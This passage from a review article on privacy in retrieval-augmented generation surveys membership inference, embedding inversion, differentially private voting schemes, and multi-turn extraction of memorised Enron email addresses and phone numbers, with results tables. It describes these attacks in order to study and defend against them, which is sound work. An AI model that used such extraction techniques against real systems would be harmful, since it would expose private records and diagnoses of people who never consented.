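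About 56% of the papers mainly concern attacks, while 36% concern protections. The most studied protection was removing identifying details from the documents. Only about 40% of the papers published code, and 24% discussed practical matters such as speed. The reviewers found very few tests on live systems and no tests of several protections used in sequence, such as cleaning the documents, filtering the queries and then checking the answers. The reviewers' search ended in July 2025, so it missed the most recent work, including *LeakDojo*.

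### Finding out whether a document is in the datastore

An outsider can learn something private without recovering any text, by finding out whether a particular document is in the datastore. Attempting this is called membership inference. If a clinic's system stores only the records of patients with one disease, confirming that it holds someone's record reveals that person's diagnosis. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) makes the same point about contracts and internal compliance documents.

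The attack exploits the improvement that retrieval is meant to bring. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that systems tend to answer more confidently, and in words closer to the document, when that document is in their datastore. Someone who already has a copy can test whether the datastore contains it by asking about its contents and measuring how well the answers match. One published method uses 30 natural-sounding questions for each document, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026).

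*DCMI* (2025) points out that similar documents make the signal less reliable, because the system may answer almost as well from a near match. This problem does not arise for a document that resembles no other, so the rare records for which retrieval is most useful are probably the easiest to detect.

Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen stored document above one that is not stored. Guessing gives 0.5. The survey *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of the *LeakDojo* team) reports AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66 for unprotected systems in two studies. Both studies drew the stored and non-stored documents from different populations, so an attack could do well partly by recognising where a text came from, as with the image-generator prompts in I2P++.

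Systems that retrieve worked examples have the same weakness. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) reports successful attacks on systems that retrieve one example for each question, even when the attacker has only a paraphrase of the stored text. These systems resemble REINA and Class-RAG. If a company fills a classifier's library with prompts from real users, a successful attack could reveal that someone had sent a particular prompt.

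### Recovering text from embeddings

Private text can be partly recovered from its embedding. Some organisations keep only the embeddings of sensitive documents because they assume this is impossible, an assumption that *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) calls common. The paper describes work from 2023 in which one model guessed the text from its embedding and another repeatedly corrected the guess, which recovered substantial parts of the original. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, researchers had recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence as early as 2020.

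*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which set out to reproduce the 2023 results, explains how the correction works. The program embeds its current guess of the text, subtracts the result from the target embedding and uses the difference to choose a better guess. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the stored embeddings and access to the model that made them, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes. Someone who can only ask the system questions has neither, so the danger comes from someone who steals the database or from an outside company that hosts it.

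A common defence is to add random noise to the embeddings, which makes the text harder to reconstruct. The noise also moves each embedding away from its correct position, so too much of it makes the search return the wrong entries. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't help, because an attacker can undo this by rescaling them all to the same length.

An attacker could often read the stored text without reconstructing it from embeddings, because most systems for retrieval-augmented generation store each passage beside its embedding. Bodea and colleagues found no paper about protecting those stored passages. Anyone who copied a kNN-LM's datastore with its entries in their original order could also read the text from the values.

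### Differential privacy

Cleaning and filtering reduce leakage in tests, but they can't guarantee that a new attack will fail. Differential privacy offers a guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the output. Imagine two datastores that differ in only one person's record. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[output is in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output is in S, without the record] + δ

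and the same holds with the two datastores swapped. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell the two apart. At ε = 1, the record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 10, it can make the output about 22,000 times as likely.

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, applied this idea by making documents vote. Their system writes an answer as follows:

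1. It retrieves 30 to 50 documents and gives each one to a separate copy of the language model.
2. Each copy proposes the next token, based on the question, its one document and the answer so far.
3. The system counts how many copies agree with the token that the model would choose without any document. It adds random noise to the count and to a threshold of half the votes. If the noisy count is above the noisy threshold, it outputs that token.
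4. Otherwise, it adds noise to the votes for the leading proposals and outputs the winner. This uses up part of the privacy budget, the total ε allowed for the answer.

Changing one person's document changes at most one vote, and the noise is large enough to hide that change. The third step saves the budget for words that depend on the documents. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, an earlier version without this step used up its budget after "The Great Gatsby is a" and never reached "novel".

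A model with 1.3 billion weights answered 48% of TriviaQA questions correctly with a total ε of 5, 57% with 10 and 61% with 40. Across the models and question sets, the system mostly needed an ε of at least 10 to do better than the same model without retrieval. An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee because it allows membership inference attacks to reach an AUC as high as 0.99995. In Zhang's survey, attacks on protected systems with ε = 10 had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.53, about the same as guessing, but they failed because the noisy voting happened to defeat them. A better attack might succeed without violating the guarantee.

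#### Why a fact in one document gets lost

Koga and colleagues left out every question with fewer than 20 relevant documents in Wikipedia. They explain that differentially private methods would probably fail on such questions, since replacing one document would change the output too much. Among the remaining questions, the system tended to do better on those with more relevant documents. Their results therefore show that private retrieval can recall facts that many documents support, but they don't cover the rare facts for which retrieval is most valuable.

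Suppose only one of the 40 documents retrieved for a vote contains the answer, and the other 39 copies of the model propose the token that the model would choose without retrieval. The system will output that token unless the noise closes a gap of 19 votes. With an ε of 2 for each token, one of the team's settings, the noise does so less than 1% of the time. Even then, the right answer has only one vote against 39. If the other copies proposed different tokens instead, the right answer would still be only one of many proposals.

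A better algorithm could not remove the conflict, because it follows from the definition. Say that one document contains a ten-digit phone number, and that without the document the system would produce this number with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001, the probability with the document is at most

22,026 × 0.0000000001 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. A system that meets this guarantee can't reliably tell anyone the number, whether the person asking is a thief or a doctor with a good reason to call.

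The limit is looser for facts that are easier to guess. Without the relevant document, a system might guess someone's birthday with a probability of 1 in 365. With the document and ε = 1, it can be right at most about 0.8% of the time. With ε = 10, the formula gives a number far above 1, so the system could recall the birthday, but only because the guarantee provides almost no protection.

This is the same conflict that Feldman described for training, and moving the example from the weights to a datastore does not avoid it.

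The limit is even stricter for a system that shows its sources. The system cannot display a document that is missing from the datastore, so the right-hand side of the formula is just δ. Zhang's survey concludes that a private system may show an identifiable document word for word with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε. Bodea and colleagues list citing sources as a way to trace and catch leaks in answers, but a citation that displays the original text would break this guarantee.

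#### More questions and more records

Most published guarantees cover one answer to one question. Privacy losses add up, so a system with ε = 10 for each answer guarantees only ε = 1,000 after 100 answers. A tighter calculation that applies to any such system barely improves on this. The guarantee also usually covers each document separately, rather than all of a person's documents together. For a patient with 20 records, ε = 10 for each document becomes as much as ε = 200.

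Developers can also limit total privacy loss by giving each document its own privacy budget, as *Private-RAG* (2025) does, and no longer using a document once its budget runs out. Zhang's survey estimates how long documents would last if each could contribute to only one answer. A document relevant to a quarter of all questions would have an even chance of being gone in fewer than three questions, while one relevant to 1% would reach that point after about seventy. Rarely needed documents therefore stay available longest, but each answer still depends on a noisy vote that a single document can't decide.

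Another method, DP-SynRAG, uses the private documents once to write an artificial collection, then answers every question from that collection. Further questions cause no further privacy loss, provided the system never goes back to the originals. However, the program writes the new texts from whole clusters of similar documents, so a detail found in only one document is unlikely to survive, and later searches cannot recover it. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Flemings and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes one answer for each retrieved document and passes on only the words that appear most often across those answers, so it also favours what the documents have in common. According to Zhang's survey, this method begins to outperform a model without retrieval at an ε of about 2 per answer.

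All three methods protect only the datastore. Tang and colleagues, for example, assume that the language model was trained on public text and do not try to keep that text private. If developers also fine-tuned the model on the stored documents, the privacy guarantee would not cover text memorised in its weights.

Access control avoids the conflict for some uses. If the system searches only the documents a user is allowed to read, it can quote a phone number from a single record without revealing anything the user couldn't have looked up. Bodea and colleagues found that many papers recommend access control but few test it thoroughly. Access control also can't help a company that wants the public to benefit from records the public may not read.

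## Leakage of training data from the weights when retrieval is added

Retrieval can also reduce leakage. A model tends to reproduce less of its memorised training data when its input includes unrelated public text. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested this on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails. The private text was therefore in the weights and not in the datastore.

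The researchers ran two tests. In one, they gave the model 5,000 openings that often come before contact details and counted the email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses it produced from its training data. In the other, they gave it the first 100 tokens of 1,000 training texts and counted the outputs that closely matched what followed. They repeated both tests with different kinds of text added to the input.

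| Added text | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Texts reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 24 | 211 |
| An instruction to avoid sensitive content | 252 | 7 | 24 | 203 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

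With Wikipedia passages, the number of email addresses fell by 99% and the number of reconstructed texts by two thirds. The random characters were meant to test whether any added text would have the same effect. A later survey, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), repeats the conclusion that noise reduces leakage far less than retrieved text does. But the noise was only about 50 characters or tokens long (the original paper gives both units), probably much shorter than the retrieved passages, so its length could explain the difference.

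The figure of 245 is also uncertain. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, repeated the test without retrieval, using the same model and prompts but somewhat different settings. The model wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which only 27 were in the Enron part of its training data. A few others may have come from elsewhere in the Pile, but the model probably invented most of the strings.

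In the same study, addresses that appeared many times in the training data leaked far more often than rare ones. Across 63 runs with seven models, the team recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that appeared once (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (26.9%). Retrieval therefore mainly reduces leakage of details that the training text repeats often, because addresses that appeared once seldom leak from the weights anyway.

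### Conversations of ten turns

Zeng and colleagues tested single queries, but a chatbot usually keeps earlier messages and replies in the model's input. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) developed a test called CRELT to measure leakage over a whole conversation. They point out that none of the 72 papers reviewed by Bodea and colleagues measured leakage of memorised training data over a whole conversation.

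They tested GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, three open models with 6 to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. They collected 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from the Enron emails. The datastore held 200,000 Wikipedia passages of 120 words each, and for each new message the system added the two nearest passages to the model's input.

The team scanned the whole Wikipedia collection to make sure that the datastore could not supply the private details. The scan found 65 strings that resembled email addresses, such as "folding@home", and 14 that resembled phone numbers, most of which were book numbers. None of these strings was on the list of private details.

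Each conversation began with the first twelve words of a real Enron email, followed by nine fixed phrases that invite contact details. The team ran 200 conversations for each combination of settings and repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

#### Which matches count as leaks

The opening words came from the email's header and contained 3.9 real addresses on average. A model can copy these without having memorised anything. CRELT therefore counts an item only if it is on the list, does not appear in the model's input at that turn, and has not appeared in an earlier reply.

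Suppose the model repeats an address from the header, gives a different real address at turn 2, repeats that one at turn 5, and gives a real phone number at turn 7. The total for this conversation is two.

The rule on input excluded 53% of all matches for GPT-J, 36% for Pythia-6.9B and 29% for Pythia-12B. Nearly all the excluded matches were addresses from the header. In a separate experiment whose prompts contained no real contact details, the same rule excluded only 12 of 11,644 matches. The 29–53% range therefore results from this way of prompting and does not show how often researchers in other studies mistake copying for memorisation.

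### Retrieval with and without the conversation history

The table gives the average number of leaked items per ten-turn conversation. With the history cleared, the model's input contains only the current message and any retrieved passages.

| Model | History cleared, no retrieval | History cleared, retrieval | History kept, no retrieval | History kept, retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
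| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leakage by 74–83% when the conversation history was cleared between messages, but by only 26–38% when it was kept. With retrieval on, leakage was 3.6 to 4.9 times as high when the history was kept as when it was cleared. A privacy test that sends each message in a fresh conversation would therefore miss most of the training data that the same messages can extract in a single conversation.

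The 82% reduction for Pythia-12B with the history cleared depends heavily on a few prompts. Without retrieval, about 1.31 of its 1.87 items leaked in the last three turns, mostly after two phrases that mention Enron by name. Retrieval cut that to 0.06, a drop that accounts for about four fifths of the reduction. When the team added a few words from the previous reply to each phrase, Pythia-6.9B's leakage without retrieval fell from 1.68 to 0.34 items, so small changes in wording can affect leakage as much as retrieval does.

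Retrieval evidently does not reduce leakage in all settings. When the models always chose the most likely token and the history was cleared, retrieval raised GPT-J's leakage from 0.02 to 0.09 items, though both numbers are small.

Retrieval did not make more elaborate attacks work better. The team tried three attacks that build up context over several turns, for example by first discussing a particular employee. When the conversation history was kept, average leakage with retrieval ranged from 34% to 102% of the level without it.

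#### Keeping only the latest turns

A developer might hope to limit leakage by keeping only the last few turns. Khaderi and colleagues tested this with retrieval on.

| Earlier turns kept | GPT-J-6B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| All | 0.64 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

Keeping a single turn brought leakage back to the level seen with the full history, or slightly above it. Retrieval still cut leakage roughly in half in this setting.

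The order of the prompts may explain part of this result. The email header came in the first turn, and the team reports that most new items appeared in the first three turns. At turn 2, a system that keeps only the previous turn has the same history as one that keeps everything, so the two can differ only from turn 3. Placing the header later, or following it with several unrelated questions, would better show how long its effect lasts.

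Clearing the history completely worked best, but a chatbot that does this cannot answer a follow-up question such as "and what about the second one?"

### Random passages in place of retrieved ones

To find out whether the content of the passages mattered, the team replaced them with two random passages of the same length from the same collection. They then calculated how much of retrieval's effect remained:

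share reproduced = (leakage with no passages − leakage with random passages) / (leakage with no passages − leakage with retrieved passages)

With the history cleared, retrieval lowered GPT-J's leakage by 0.38 items, from 0.51 to 0.13. Random passages achieved 91% of that reduction, and the share was 96% for Pythia-6.9B and 99.5% for Pythia-12B. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from having extra text in the input.

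With the history kept, the shares were 47%, 78% and 69%. These figures are less reliable because leakage was significantly lower with random passages than with no passages only for Pythia-6.9B. The rest of the effect could come from the content of the retrieved passages or from chance.

Zeng and colleagues suggested that a model relies less on its training data when it can use retrieved text. The results with random passages suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model continues the kind of text in its input. A request for a phone number looks less like part of an email when it follows two encyclopaedia passages. Earlier turns that contain an email header or an email-like reply would make the request look like part of an email again, which would explain why conversation history weakens the protection.

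But Wikipedia contains little information relevant to a request for an Enron employee's number, so the retrieved passages were probably almost as irrelevant as the random ones. The experiment does not show what happens when the passages help answer the question.

If this explanation is right, retrieval should protect a kNN-LM much less, because the neighbours change only the final probabilities and not the model's input. With λ = 0.25, a memorised digit that the model gives a probability of 0.99 still has a probability of at least 0.74, so it remains the most likely choice. This fits the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which adding a Wikipedia datastore to a model fine-tuned on the emails reduced leakage only slightly.

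### Recall and good guesses

A model can output a real address without having memorised it. Many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model can guess the address from a name in its input. With retrieval on and the history kept, the models could have built 42–54% of the counted addresses from words in the input or the same reply. With the history cleared, the share was 23–37%, probably because the input contained fewer names.

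Removing all these addresses hardly changed the main result, and keeping the history still multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.4. The phone numbers are also hard to explain as guesses. Keeping the first six digits of each number a model produced and guessing the last four would give a number on the list 4–7% of the time, whereas the models' own numbers were on it 21–41% of the time.

The distinction between what a model disclosed and what it memorised matters outside research, because lawyers now often cite memorisation studies in court. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out the conditions under which a copied passage is valid evidence that a model memorised it, and warns that some claims in litigation go beyond the evidence. Khaderi and colleagues say their counts measure how many real details a model disclosed, not how many it had memorised.

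An attacker also learns less than is disclosed, because only 18–28% of the new strings that looked like email addresses were on the list, and someone without the list could not easily tell which were real.

### Where the protection may not hold

All three models are old and small by current standards, and none had been trained to hold conversations. Newer chat models may respond differently to retrieved text and to requests for private details. Replies were limited to 64 tokens, so longer ones might have leaked more. All the private details came from one company's emails. The method also works only when researchers know what a model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models.

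The protection also depends on attackers having to use the retrieval system, but anyone can download these three models and query them without added text.

Zeng and colleagues suggest retrieving public or carefully cleaned text to protect training data, but Khaderi and colleagues advise against relying on retrieval for privacy. Their results support this advice, since retrieval reduced leakage by only about a third when the system kept the full history.

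Both recommendations assume a datastore without private text. When Zeng and colleagues used the other email collection as the datastore, the model revealed 20 email addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses from it. With retrieval, the total number of email addresses revealed still fell from 245 to 24, but the number of phone numbers rose from 27 to 82.

Both teams measured the protection when the added text did not come from the private training text. If the datastore were built from that private text, the search could place in the model's input the same details that the added text was supposed to make the model less likely to reproduce. Neither team tested this, but in the kNN-LM experiment by Huang and colleagues, adding a datastore of the emails to a model fine-tuned on them nearly doubled the number of identifiers that leaked.

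CRELT's count would also be misleading for such a system, because it excludes everything in the retrieved passages. If the search returned a private phone number and the model repeated it, the count would stay at zero.
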